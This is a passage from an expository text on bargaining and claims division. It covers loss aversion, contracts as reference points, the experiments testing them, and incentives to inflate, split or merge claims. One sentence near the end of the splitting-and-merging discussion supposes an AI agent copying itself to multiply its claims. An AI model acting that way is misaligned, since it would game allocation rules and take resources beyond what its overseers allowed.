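Shalev then assumes that each party can influence what the other expects, for example by appearing confident, but can't change its own expectations. At 60 and 40, the second party could gain by persuading the first to expect only 50, because they would then agree on an equal split. A pair of reference points is *stable* if neither party can gain in this way. Only one self-supporting pair is also stable, and when the parties are dividing money it gives the first party the share

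(1 + μ₂) / (2 + μ₁ + μ₂)

If both bargainers are equally loss averse, each gets half. If the first has a loss aversion of μ = 1 and the second has none, the first gets only a third. The more loss-averse bargainer suffers more if the talks fail, because it would get nothing instead of the share it expected, so it concedes more to reach a deal.

Shalev also considers the same parties bargaining repeatedly. Each party's expectation starts from its last payoff, and the other party can shift it by a small amount that shrinks over time. If neither uses a strategy that is plainly inferior to another, the agreements approach the stable division from any starting point, so an old advantage between equally loss-averse parties gradually disappears. If the parties could not shift each other's expectations, they would repeat the division of 60 and 40 every time.

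### Offers that raise expectations

Reference points can also change during the talks, since someone who has turned down 45 may regard a later offer of 40 as a loss. Driesen, Perea and Peters (2012), in *Alternating offers bargaining with loss aversion*, add this to Rubinstein's game of alternating offers. Each party's reference point starts at zero and becomes the highest offer it has refused. In the equilibrium they construct, the other party accepts the first offer, so the reference points stay at zero. The prospect of a refusal still affects how much the first party offers. As in Shalev's model, a party's loss aversion lowers its own share and raises the other's.

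Compte and Jehiel (2003), in *Bargaining with reference dependent preferences*, use a simpler payoff, x − r, which gives losses no extra weight. In their model, talks can break down and start again. When this happens, each party's new reference point depends on its old one and on the best offer it received before the breakdown. A generous offer is therefore risky, because it can raise the other side's reference point in the next phase. The parties may concede only gradually and agree late, and the resulting waste may remain even if they lose almost nothing by waiting for another round.

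Keskin describes an extreme version by Duozhe Li (2007), in which a party gets the same negative payoff from any agreement worth less than the best offer it has refused, however small the difference. The parties again make gradual concessions, and if they are infinitely patient, delay destroys half of what they are dividing.

These models make different predictions about delay largely because they differ in how a refused offer affects later payoffs. Prior claims may also matter. In the model of Tarık Kara and colleagues (2021), old offers lose their influence after a few rounds. According to Keskin, this model normally leads to immediate agreement, but delay becomes possible if the parties already have positive reference points when bargaining begins.

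### Contributions and outside options

Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues (2023), in *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, tested two possible reference points: what each party could get by walking away and what each had put in. They had 264 students in Oslo bargain in pairs over a sum that shrank by 10 percent after each round. The students took turns making offers, and the student receiving an offer (the responder) could accept it, make a counteroffer, or walk away.

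In one experiment, students always bargained over a sum of 80, and each had an *outside option* of 20 or 60. If a responder walked away, she got her outside option and the proposer got nothing, so this kind of outside option differs from a disagreement payoff.

In the other experiment, each student contributed 20 or 60 to the sum, and both got nothing if the responder walked away. Some groups received their outside options or contributions at random. In the other groups, students earned them in a ten-minute coding task, where the better half got 60 and the rest got 20. Brekke and colleagues expected students to feel more strongly about amounts they had earned. Contract theorists similarly assume that when parties agree on terms under competition, a side that later gets less than those terms feels aggrieved.

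The theory uses the straight-line payoff from the start of this section, with r as a share of what remains of the sum. Loss aversion then makes no difference if the reference point is the outside option, because a responder never has to accept less than she could get by leaving.

Contributions are different, because a responder who is offered less than she put in can refuse and make a counteroffer that removes her loss. A proposer who wants immediate agreement must therefore offer a split closer to what each person contributed. Without loss aversion, the proposer would get 52.6 percent whatever the two had contributed. With a μ of 0.31, Brekke and colleagues' estimate for earned contributions, a proposer who put in three quarters of the sum gets 61 percent, and one who put in a quarter gets 43 percent.

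The results for outside options were broadly as predicted. Responders with an option of 60 got between 70 and 75 percent of the sum on average, those with 20 got between 42 and 52 percent, and earning the option made no statistically significant difference. But the theory also predicts that nobody will walk away, and responders did so in 26 percent of these games when the options were random and 41 percent when they were earned. Many walked away after a first offer worth less than their option. Brekke and colleagues suggest that some proposers thought it unfair for the responder to get 60 out of 80 and hoped she would accept a more equal split.

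The contributions produced a less tidy result. The table gives the responder's average share in percent, counting a walkout as zero, beside the shares that the theory implies for a μ of 0.31:

| Contributions (responder, proposer) | Random | Earned | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 20, 60 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 38.9 |
| 60, 20 | 47.7 | 44.9 | 56.7 |
| 60, 60 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 47.7 |

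As predicted, responders who had put in less than the proposer got a smaller share, and the difference was larger when the contributions were earned. Responders who had put in more got slightly less than half, although the prediction was well over half. Brekke and colleagues conclude that a larger contribution helps only the party that makes the first offer.

Brekke and colleagues suggest self-serving bias as a possible reason. A proposer who had contributed 60 asked for a proportional split, and one who had contributed 20 offered an equal split. If the responder rejected the offer, the proposer might walk away and leave both with nothing, so a cautious responder would accept. In a pilot study where nobody could walk away, earning a larger contribution also helped responders. They left the pilot results out of their main analysis because the observations may not have been independent.

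Walkouts also affect how we should read the averages. When the proposer had contributed 60 and the responder 20, walkouts ended 16 percent of games with earned contributions and 6 percent of games with random ones. In the remaining games, the responder's average share was 40.0 percent with earned contributions and 43.8 percent with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Responders who had contributed 60 against the proposer's 20 got 54 percent in the games without a walkout, which is much closer to the theory. But they got 52 percent when the contributions were random. So larger contributions seem to have brought somewhat larger shares in both roles when the students reached agreement, and there is little sign that earning the contributions changed the terms. Earning them may have made students with small contributions more willing to walk away.

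### How strong is loss aversion?

Brekke and colleagues fitted their model to the contribution games and estimated 1 + μ at 1.20 for random contributions and 1.31 for earned ones. Both estimates are far below Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 and at the low end of what experiments on individual decisions usually find. They are rough, because each student played several games and the calculation treats every game as independent. The fit attributes any effect of contributions to loss aversion, although some of it may come from the students' ideas of fairness.

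Researchers also disagree about the endowment effect, which economists have long used as evidence for loss aversion. The effect is that people often ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. *The Endowment Effect* (Ericson and Fuster, 2013) reviews studies that question how reliably this happens in the laboratory and how much it matters elsewhere. Some psychologists have proposed explanations other than loss aversion. Another possibility is that people do dislike losses but measure them from what they expected to have rather than from what they own, as in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Koszegi and Rabin, 2004).

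Brekke and colleagues point out that reference points based on expectations would give the same results in their game as the standard model, because the game has only one equilibrium and fully informed players would expect it. On this view, a contribution or an old promise stops mattering once the person with the claim no longer expects it to be met. Loss aversion can make a claim that can't be met affect the division only if that person still measures gains and losses from it.

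## Can a contract fix what each side feels owed?

If people judge a deal by what they expected or felt entitled to, they could avoid some quarrels by settling those expectations early. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that this is part of what a contract is for, because it shapes what each side feels owed. Before their paper, economists had usually assumed that an existing contract affects later bargaining only through the disagreement point, since either side can insist on its terms if the talks fail.

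### Aggrievement and shading

In Hart and Moore's example, a father hires a caterer for his daughter's wedding. Six months ahead, he can choose among many caterers, and the caterer can choose among many weddings. A week ahead, neither can easily find anyone else. They sign a contract six months ahead and, a week before the wedding, settle whatever it left open.

A court can check whether the caterer served food, but not whether the cake was any good. Each side can therefore stay within the letter of the contract and still perform less well than it could, which Hart and Moore call *shading*. The caterer can skimp on ingredients, and the father can quibble over details or pay late. Hart and Moore assume that performing well costs about as much as performing badly, so people perform well if they feel well treated and shade if they don't. They describe this as follows:

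- Each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits, as long as the other party would still be willing to trade.
- A party's *aggrievement* is the difference between that outcome and what it gets.
- An aggrieved party shades until the other has lost θ times the aggrievement, where θ is a number between 0 and 1.

The buyer's final payoff is therefore

buyer's gain from the trade − θ × seller's aggrievement

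and the same holds for the seller with the roles reversed.

Suppose a service is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, and they reach the late date without a contract. Any price from 0 to 100 is possible, so the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller feels entitled to receive 100. If they settle on 40, the buyer is aggrieved by 40 and the seller by 60. Their total aggrievement is 100 at any price, so shading always destroys 100θ. Paying the seller more doesn't reduce this loss, because the buyer's aggrievement rises by as much as the seller's falls. A promise not to shade doesn't help either, since no court could enforce it.

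If the parties fix the price at the early date, they have nothing left to argue about and neither shades its performance. Hart and Moore think the parties accept the early price because it comes from a competitive market, where no seller gets more and no buyer pays less. If the parties don't write that price down, it stops limiting what they feel owed. By the late date, each may believe that its own contribution deserves a larger reward.

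### A fixed price or a range of prices?

The drawback of a fixed price is that conditions may change. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost depend on which of three states occurs:

| State | Probability | Value to buyer | Cost to seller | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| High cost | 0.2 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Normal | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 80 |

Both parties can see which state has occurred but can't prove it in court, so an enforceable contract can't set a separate price for each state. Either party may also decline to trade. If they always traded and never shaded, their expected surplus would be 60.

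With a fixed price of 60, the buyer and seller trade in the low-value and normal states, but the seller refuses when her cost is 80. The expected surplus is 0.2 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 56. A fixed price of 80 would instead rule out trade in the low-value state and give an expected surplus of 52.

A contract that permits any price from 60 to 80 allows trade in every state. In the low-value state, the seller can't hope for more than 60 because the buyer won't pay it. In the high-cost state, the buyer can't hope to pay less than 80 because the seller won't accept it. But in the normal state, the buyer feels entitled to a price of 60 and the seller to 80. Their aggrievement adds up to 20, which reduces the expected surplus by 0.6 × 20θ, to 60 − 12θ. The range therefore beats the fixed price of 60 only if θ is below one third. With no contract, the parties would quarrel over the whole gain in every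 state, and the expected surplus would be 60 − 60θ.

The threshold of one third depends on the assumption that people feel entitled to the best permitted outcome. Hart and Moore also consider people who feel entitled only to what they expect. If the buyer always picks the lowest workable price, the seller expects 64 on average, so in the normal state she gets 4 less than she feels entitled to, instead of 20 less. A flexible contract therefore still causes some loss, but a smaller one than under the first assumption.

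Flexibility is more useful for terms other than price, because a change in price only moves money from one party to the other. Suppose a host hires a musician before knowing which of two composers will suit the guests. The host values the right composer 30 more, and the musician finds the other one easier by 5. If the host chooses on the night, the musician is aggrieved by 5 and, with θ at ½, the loss is 2.5. If the contract names a composer in advance, the choice is wrong half the time and the loss is then 25, or 12.5 on average. Hart and Moore use this reasoning to explain why employment contracts often fix the wage and let the employer choose the task.

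A contract doesn't always control what people feel entitled to. An employee may be happy with her wage until the firm hires a less skilled colleague for more. Hart and Moore show that if the market will provide a clear price when the parties trade, they may do better to sign nothing beforehand and use that price. An early catering contract therefore makes more sense for a wedding in six months than for one in five years, since prices may change a great deal over five years.

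### Rigid and flexible contracts in the laboratory

Hart and Moore acknowledged that no single experiment supported their assumptions. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested them with students in Zurich. In each of 15 periods, two buyers and two sellers met in a new group. Each buyer could buy one unit and each seller could sell two, so the sellers had to compete. A normal-quality unit was worth 140 to the buyer and a low-quality unit was worth 100. Low quality cost the seller 5 more to provide, so a seller who shaded by delivering it also reduced her own payoff.

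A unit of normal quality cost the seller 20 to make with a probability of 80 percent, and 80 with a probability of 20 percent. Before anyone knew the cost, each buyer chose a type of contract. For a rigid contract, an auction set one price, which started at 35 and rose until a seller accepted it. For a flexible contract, the auction set only the lowest permitted price, and the buyer later chose any price from there up to 140. The rigid price was never high enough to cover a cost of 80, so when the cost was 80, parties with a rigid contract didn't trade and each got 10.

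If everyone cared only about money, buyers would always choose the flexible contract. They could pay 35 under either type when the cost was low, and the flexible contract also allowed them to trade when the cost was high. In fact, they chose the rigid contract half the time:

| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average price at low cost | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality at low cost | 94% | 75% |
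| Normal quality at high cost | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers shaded more under flexible contracts than under rigid ones, even though the flexible contracts paid them more. A simple dislike of unequal payoffs can't explain this, because the rigid contracts gave sellers the smaller share. Buyers had to pay at least 75 under a flexible contract to get the same quality as under a rigid one.

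Shading also fell when Fehr and colleagues lowered the top of the flexible range from 140 to 95. When costs were high, the buyer could then pay only 95. This was slightly less than buyers had been paying, yet sellers provided normal quality 95 percent of the time, up from 70 percent. It is hard to see why removing prices that buyers rarely paid would have this effect unless sellers had been comparing their pay with those prices.

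The case for rigid contracts is weaker than the case for the psychology behind them. Buyer and seller together earned about 96 points under either type of contract, so the rigid contract mostly shifted money from sellers to buyers. The individual results are also less decisive than they look. Of the 68 sellers, 51 behaved as the theory predicts, but 27 of those 51 never shaded, which self-interest also predicts.

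### Does the price have to come from a market?

To test the role of competition, Fehr and colleagues replaced the auction with random draws from the earlier auction results. Prices were the same as before, but the share of normal quality in rigid contracts fell from 94 to 84 percent. The rigid contract was no longer more profitable for buyers, and they chose it only 28 percent of the time.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder's *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (2009) describes an earlier experiment in which the drop was larger. The buyer already knew the price when choosing the type of contract, and only 67 percent of rigid contracts led to normal quality. Sellers seem to resent a buyer who knowingly commits them to a low price more than one who leaves the price to an auction.

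However, Bartling and Schmidt point out in *Reference Points in Renegotiations* (2012) that the earlier experiment removed both competition between sellers and their agreement to the terms. Sellers hadn't agreed to the random device's price either, since none had pressed a button to accept it. The results could therefore mean that people respect terms they consented to, whether or not those terms came from a market.

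Erlei and Reinhold, in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, raise a different objection, based on reciprocity. A buyer who wants to share the gains has to choose the flexible contract, so choosing it may look kind and choosing the rigid one may look mean. They compared the original experiment with one in which buyers didn't choose the contract, and according to Bartling and Schmidt the results supported this reading. But if sellers were only rewarding kind choices, they should have shaded less under flexible contracts, and they didn't. Reciprocity alone therefore can't explain the main result, although a buyer who seems generous at first may raise the seller's hopes and then disappoint them with a low price.

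### Why doesn't renegotiation remove the loss?

In the example with three states, a fixed price of 60 prevents a trade worth 20 when the seller's cost is high. Both parties know this, so they could agree on a new price. If they renegotiated only in that state, they would quarrel over the 20 and lose 20θ of it. The expected surplus would be 60 − 4θ, which is more than the price range yields whenever θ is above zero.

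Hart and Moore doubt that renegotiation would stay limited to one state. Once the seller knows the price can change when her cost is high, she may feel entitled to a higher price in the normal state too. The fixed price then has the same effect as the range, and the surplus is again 60 − 12θ. They prefer to assume the parties can't change a price without an objective justification, such as an extra service, and they think courts and social custom treat price changes similarly. The argument for writing a range into the contract depends heavily on this assumption.

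Hart (2009), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, considers parties who may try to renegotiate a fixed price. They normally accept the price, but when value or cost is unusually high or low, one party holds out for better terms and both withdraw their cooperation. Linking the price to an index can make holding out less tempting.

Fehr and colleagues did not allow renegotiation in their 2011 experiment, but Bartling and Schmidt studied it directly. In their experiment, a seller in Munich offered to deliver a good on Wednesday at a fixed price. The good was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other. If another day turned out to be the right one, the seller could offer to change the day for an extra payment. If the buyer refused, the seller delivered on Wednesday at the old price.

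Other pairs bargained without having signed a contract. Bartling and Schmidt gave them the same possible payoffs and disagreement payoffs as the pairs with contracts. Only the history differed, so this is close to an experimental version of the two firms with one budget. Sellers with a contract asked for an extra 14.9 on average, and those without one asked for an extra 27.0. Buyers with a contract were also more likely to refuse a given increase. For increases of up to 25, they refused 10 of 171, while buyers without a contract refused 1 of 77.

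Selection could explain some of the difference, because buyers had rejected 12 percent of the original contracts and may have screened out the greediest sellers. But when Bartling and Schmidt dropped the highest 12 percent of demands from the pairs without contracts, the average demand was still 24.3. The published version, *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015), also concludes that contracts affect bargaining beyond their effect on threat points.

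Competition did not strengthen this effect. When two sellers competed for the original contract, the average price fell from 64.3 to 24.8, but the winners later asked for an extra 35.6. This counts against Hart and Moore's claim that a competitive price makes both sides surer of what they are owed. A seller who resented a low price in the Zurich experiments could only lower the quality at her own expense, whereas sellers in Munich could ask for more money, and many did.

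The Munich results also fit other explanations. Bartling and Schmidt mention a model by Fabian Herweg and Schmidt in which loss aversion makes buyers resist any increase over the contract price. *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* (2021) explores promise-keeping norms, which could make asking for more money seem like a breach of faith. The experiment shows that a signed price influences later bargaining, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible.

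Parties might also reduce the loss by explaining in advance how they will use a flexible contract. In our example, the buyer could promise to pay 60 unless the seller's cost is 80. Hart and Moore expected this to have limited benefits, because a seller can persuade herself that her circumstances deserve the higher price. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder later let buyers announce their intended prices without committing to them. Bartling and Schmidt report that these announcements reduced shading, but that flexible contracts still caused more of it than rigid ones. The trade-off also remained when buyers could change the agreed price without the seller's consent.

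In a slightly different experiment, Jordi Brandts, Gary Charness and Matthew Ellman let both sides talk freely. Flexible contracts then became much more efficient than rigid ones, and people chose them considerably more often. A rigid price may therefore be most useful to parties who have little chance to talk.

### Agreeing on principles instead of prices

Buyers and sellers can't discuss every event in advance. Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, suggest that the two sides write *guiding principles* into the contract, to apply when something unforeseen happens. The main ones are loyalty, which means treating the other side's interests as comparable to one's own, and equity, which means trying to divide resources and risks proportionately.

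Frydlinger and Hart give the example of a health authority and a group of hospital doctors. Suppose family doctors stop caring for their own patients in hospital, so the group's workload rises. Extra staff would cost the authority 10 and spare the hospital doctors a burden worth 20. Under the usual theory, the hospital doctors would pay the authority between 10 and 20 to hire the staff. Frydlinger and Hart think the doctors would refuse to pay for help they already feel entitled to. The authority therefore does nothing, which wastes a possible gain of 10, and the doctors shade by 20θ.

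With guiding principles, each side decides what would be reasonable by choosing the outcome that maximises

(1 − λ) × (own payoff)^ρ + λ × (other's payoff)^ρ

Here λ is the weight on the other side's payoff, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how readily a side accepts lopsided outcomes. Each side's payoff is measured from its worst outcome. If λ is zero, the authority thinks it should provide no help and the doctors think the authority should provide all of it. If λ is one third and ρ is ½, the authority thinks a third of the help is reasonable and the doctors think eight ninths is. With θ at 0.4, the total loss falls from 18 to about 11. If λ reached one half, both sides would consider two thirds reasonable and neither side would shade.

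Frydlinger and Hart assume that principles in a contract make people care more about the other side when they judge what is fair, and the benefit comes from this assumption. They also assume that the principles don't make anyone more willing to punish. I doubt this second assumption, because people who have signed a promise of loyalty may be angrier when the other side seems to break it, which would raise θ and offset some of the gain.

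The evidence so far is suggestive at best. The article, published in print in 2024, describes companies and public bodies that used such principles successfully, and the 2019 version of *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* also draws on interviews. Frydlinger, a lawyer, helped develop the approach, so he is not a neutral observer of its success. Parties willing to sign a loyalty clause may also have trusted each other more from the start. Researchers would need to compare similar relationships with and without the clause to separate its effect from that of trust.

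## What keeps parties from inflating their claims?

A signed contract leaves little room to argue about the size of a claim, but many claims have no such record. Without one, a party whose share depends on its claim has a reason to overstate it.

Suppose two parties divide 100 and each has a true claim of 60. If both tell the truth, the proportional rule gives each 50. If the first party says 90 instead, it gets 60 and the honest party gets 40. The second party can restore the equal split by also saying 90, but then each has a reason to go higher. If 100 is the most anyone may claim, both end up claiming 100, and no one can tell from their claims what they are really owed.

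The other rules reward exaggeration to different degrees. The table gives the first party's award when the second truthfully claims 60:

| First party's stated claim | Proportional | Equal losses | Talmud | Equal awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (true) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 60 | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 94.3 | 100 | 70 | 50 |

The Talmud award stops rising at 70 because that rule in effect truncates claims at the size of the estate. Truncating claims under the proportional rule too would reduce the award for a claim of 1,000 from 94.3 to 62.5. Truncation removes any gain from inflating a claim beyond the size of the estate, but exaggerating within that limit still increases a party's award.

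The equal awards rule ignores any part of a claim above an equal share, so a party whose true claim already exceeds that share gains nothing by exaggerating. A party with a smaller claim can gain. If 100 units are divided between parties with true claims of 30 and 90, the rule awards them 30 and 70, but the first party could claim 50 and get 50. The extra 20 would benefit a creditor who is owed 30, but not a shop that can sell only 30 units. The rule therefore works best when claims measure what the parties can use.

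Its main drawback is that it also ignores real differences in what people are owed. If one creditor is truly owed 60 and another 300, each gets 50 of the 100 available.

### When nobody can check the claims

In *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) studied a game in which the parties report their own claims and a rule then divides the estate. If the rule hands out the whole estate, treats equal claims equally and never gives a larger claim a smaller award, every equilibrium in which the parties don't randomise divides the estate equally.

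If there is a largest permitted claim, a party that makes that claim gets at least as much as anyone else. Every party can therefore secure at least an equal share, and if they all do, nobody gets more than that.

Ashlagi and colleagues also tried a different condition, under which stating a larger claim never reduces a party's own award. The result then holds for up to three parties but not for more. The working paper, *A Noncooperative Support for Equal Division in Estate Division Problems*, restores the result for more than three by also requiring that no party can change someone else's award without changing its own.

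If the two department heads could each claim any salary up to the whole budget, they would each end up with 1,025 points, the same as under the standard bargaining solutions when the firm had made no promises. So a group that can't check claims may adopt an elaborate rule for dividing by claims and still get the same division as it would without claims.

### Claiming particular parts of the estate

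O'Neill's original paper also contained a game in which the size of each entitlement is fixed and the parties choose *which part* of the estate to claim. *Claim games for estate division problems* (Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2013) describes the estate as a line of length E. Each party marks parts of the line whose total length equals its entitlement, and each part is split equally among the parties that marked it. The parties therefore try to avoid marking the same parts as others.

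In the firm, the line is 2,050 points long and the heads must mark 1,660 and 830 points of it, so their claims overlap by at least 440. In equilibrium the overlap is exactly 440, and the heads split it equally, which gives them 1,440 and 610. Although neither head was trying to be fair, this is the contested garment division.

Peters and colleagues also give an example with an estate of 4 and entitlements of 4, 2 and 1. The first party has to mark the whole estate. The other two mark separate parts, so each shares its part only with the first, and the first keeps the remaining unit. The payoffs are 2.5, 1 and 0.5. The Talmud and random arrival rules give the same awards, but the proportional rule gives about 2.29, 1.14 and 0.57.

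As long as the estate covers at least half of the total entitlements, no part has more than two claimants in equilibrium. If three parties shared a part, each would get a third of it. Some other part would then have only one claimant, and at least two of the three could get half of that part by moving a claim there.

Peters and colleagues then use other rules to divide contested parts and let the parties place several claims on the same part of the estate. If each party can place only whole claims and no entitlement exceeds the estate, a wide range of rules leads to the same equilibria for large estates.

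When parties can place fractions of a claim, the outcome depends more on how they divide the contested parts. Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues (2011), in *Non-cooperative solutions for estate division problems*, analysed the game with proportional sharing. As Peters and colleagues report, each party then spreads its claim evenly over the whole estate, so the final division is proportional. If the parties instead divide each part by equal awards, the final division follows the equal awards rule. Such results are hard to count as independent support for either rule, since the game already uses that rule to divide each part.

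The game clarifies when truncation makes sense. Suppose a party's entitlement is larger than the estate. If the parties can place only whole claims and share each part by equal awards, this party claims everything once and can't gain from the rest of its entitlement, so the result is the same as truncating its claim to the size of the estate. Under proportional sharing, the party can increase its share by placing its extra claims on parts it has already claimed. Under equal losses, the game has no equilibrium when any party's entitlement exceeds the estate.

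O'Neill's game doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because it takes the entitlements as given. With two parties and no entitlement above the estate E, each gets half of (E + own entitlement − other's entitlement). A party who added one unit to her entitlement before the game would therefore gain half a unit.

### Splitting and merging claims

A party can also manipulate a division without changing the total of the claims. In the first example, if one of the two parties splits its true claim of 60 into two claims of 30 and registers the second under another name, the equal awards rule pays 30 on each and leaves the other party with 40. The party that split its claim gets 60 in total, the same as it would get under the proportional rule by claiming 90.

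Existing claimants can do something similar by transferring claims among themselves. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. Equal awards gives 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of her claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor gets 2. The first two creditors together get 4 instead of 3.5, so a side payment can leave both better off.

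The equal losses rule creates the opposite incentive. With claims of 60, 30 and 30 on an estate of 100, the two small creditors get 46.7 between them. If they merge, they get 50, because they now count as one party when the rule divides the losses.

Under the proportional rule, splitting or merging claims doesn't change a group's total award, because that award depends only on the group's total claim. Ju and colleagues prove that no other rule has this property if it hands out the whole estate, gives nobody a negative award and covers at least three potential claimants. The result holds even if the property is required only for pairs who merge their claims, or only for single claimants who split a claim in two.

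The main idea of the proof is simple. Fix the estate E and the total of the claims C. If merging the other claimants never changes their combined award, the award w(x) for a claim of x can't depend on how the other claims are divided up. Merging two claims x and y must also leave their total award unchanged:

w(x) + w(y) = w(x + y)

Awards can't be negative, so a larger claim never gets less, and the only functions that fit are straight lines through zero. A single claimant who holds all of C gets E, so w(x) = (E / C) × x.

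An equal split per head also prevents claimants from gaining by transferring claims among themselves, as long as nobody can create or remove claimants. Ju and colleagues show that, with at least three claimants and some further conditions, only equal division, proportional division and mixtures of the two do this. Requiring composition down as well, which lets the parties treat an earlier settlement as their new claims, leaves only the two pure rules.

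These results imply that no rule that divides the whole estate without negative awards can prevent both exaggeration and splitting, because the only rule that prevents splitting, proportional division, rewards exaggeration. Someone therefore has to check either the size of the claims or who the claimants are. A bankruptcy court can check debts against documents, but creditors can sell or divide those debts, so proportional division suits it. A manufacturer knows who its retailers are but not how much they can sell, which favours equal awards. Neither check is easy if claimants can multiply, as an AI agent could by copying itself.

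### Retailers and computer users

Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang described in 1997 how shortages lead retailers to order more than they need. When a manufacturer fills orders in proportion to their size, a retailer that wants 100 units and expects to get half of its order will ask for 200. Their examples included Motorola, whose distributors ran short of mobile phones at Christmas in 1992 and 1993 and then ordered far too many in late 1994. Inflated orders also mislead the manufacturer about how much customers want.

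Retailers may inflate their orders even when there is enough stock for everyone, because a large order can take stock away from competitors. Yamamoto (2024), in *A Certain Notion of Strategy Freedom under Retail Competition in Claims Problems*, looks for rules that prevent this however the retailers compete. If the supply could cover everyone's ordinary orders and the other retailers place theirs, no retailer should be able to reduce what the others get by ordering more.

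The weighted equal awards rule can achieve this. Retailer i gets

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λwᵢ)

where wᵢ is a weight that the supplier sets in advance. Suppose three shops ordinarily order 50, 25 and 15 from a supply of 90, and the smallest now orders 40. Under the proportional rule, they get 39.1, 19.6 and 31.3. Ordinary equal awards gives 32.5, 25 and 32.5, so the largest shop loses even more. If the weights match the ordinary orders, the shops get 50, 25 and 15, and the inflated order has no effect.

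The supplier needs to know the proportions of the ordinary orders to set these weights. Yamamoto proves that with three or more retailers, no rule can work for all the proportions in a range around the supplier's estimate, however narrow the range. The most the supplier can hope for is a rule under which small errors in the estimate create only small opportunities for manipulation.

Weights can be based on past sales, which car makers have used to allocate popular models. But Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere showed in 1999 that this gives dealers a reason to push up sales in slow periods, rather than inflate their orders, to earn a larger allocation later. Similarly, a country might build a dam to establish a claim to water.

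Cachon and Lariviere also found that some rules lead retailers to order exactly what they need, but that none of these rules maximises the retailers' total profit. Retailers can persuade a supplier to build more capacity by inflating their orders. A rule that stops the exaggeration can therefore lower profits, even for the retailers.

Users of shared computers have also inflated their claims. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi et al., 2011) describes a search company that gave users dedicated machines only if they kept the machines busy. Users added infinite loops to their programs. The company was using machine activity to verify demand, but users could easily fake that activity.

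Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a version of equal awards for several resources. The system finds the resource of which each user takes the largest share, then equalises those shares across users. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. One user's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and another's each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. The first user can run three tasks, which take two thirds of the memory, and the second can run two, which take two thirds of the processors. A user can't complete more tasks by overstating her needs. However, someone with urgent work gets no more than someone whose work could wait, unless the operator gives them different weights.

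### Checking claims and punishing lies

Verification lets a group keep the proportional rule and still take real differences into account. In the earlier example of two parties with true claims of 60, suppose the second is honest. An inspector checks the first party's claim with probability q, and the party gets nothing if it has lied. Claiming 90 then brings it 60 × (1 − q) on average, compared with 50 for telling the truth, so it no longer gains anything by lying once q reaches one sixth.

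A false claim of 1,000 would be worth the risk unless the group checked claims at least 47 percent of the time. If the group truncates claims at 100, checking 20 percent of the time is enough to deter any lie. Truncation is therefore more useful alongside checks than on its own.

Checking a claim costs money and requires a fact to check. A loan usually leaves a written record, but claims based on need or on effort in a joint project are much harder to verify. Heavy penalties also hurt honest claimants who have made a mistake or lost their papers.

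Some parties make claims by acting instead of stating a number, for example by building installations on a disputed island. In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a claimant who takes a share of something. The responder sees only a noisy signal of how much was taken and decides whether to accept or start a costly conflict. In every equilibrium where the responder sometimes accepts, the claimant takes as much as the responder would give up rather than fight.

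The responder must still fight when the signal looks bad enough, or the claimant would take even more. So some conflict occurs even though both sides know each other's preferences. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a tenth of what is at stake, Wolitzky's formula implies conflict about 5 percent of the time. This rises to about 30 percent if the standard deviation is half of what is at stake.

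When the two sides meet repeatedly and both see the signal, the responder can treat a certain reading as a limit that the claimant must not cross. If the signal is informative enough, the claimant may then settle for less than everything. This kind of deterrence fails for a large class of strategies when only the responder sees the signal. A shared record of what each side has taken can therefore be a better deterrent than private surveillance of the same quality.

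However, the parties may not want good monitoring. In a version where they take turns making demands, Wolitzky finds that each party does better when the other sees its demands clearly and when it sees the other's demands less clearly. A party that can't see exactly what the other is demanding is harder to pressure. An outsider may therefore have to provide the monitoring.

### The cost of being disappointed

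Loss aversion can also restrain claims even when nobody checks them. Karagözoğlu and Keskin let two loss-averse parties choose their own reference points. The talks fail with some probability, and otherwise an arbitrator applies the Gupta-Livne solution, starting from those points. A higher reference point increases a party's award if there is an agreement, but also its disappointment if the talks fail.

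Suppose two parties divide 100, get nothing if the talks fail, and must choose reference points that add up to no more than 100. Both have a loss aversion μ of 1. If the second party chooses zero, the arbitrator gives the first party 50 if it also chooses zero and 100 if it chooses 100. When p, the chance that the talks fail, is 10 percent, choosing zero is worth 45 on average and choosing 100 is worth 80, so the first party chooses 100. When p is 40 percent, the values are 30 and 20, so it chooses zero. In this example, the better choice changes from 100 to zero when p rises above one third.

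This remedy works only if talks fail often enough to frighten the parties, and each failure wastes the whole 100. It also favours whoever minds disappointment least. It restrains only people who come to expect what they claim, so it does little to deter a negotiator who demands 100 but privately expects 50.

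## Should past use or equitable sharing decide claims to a river?

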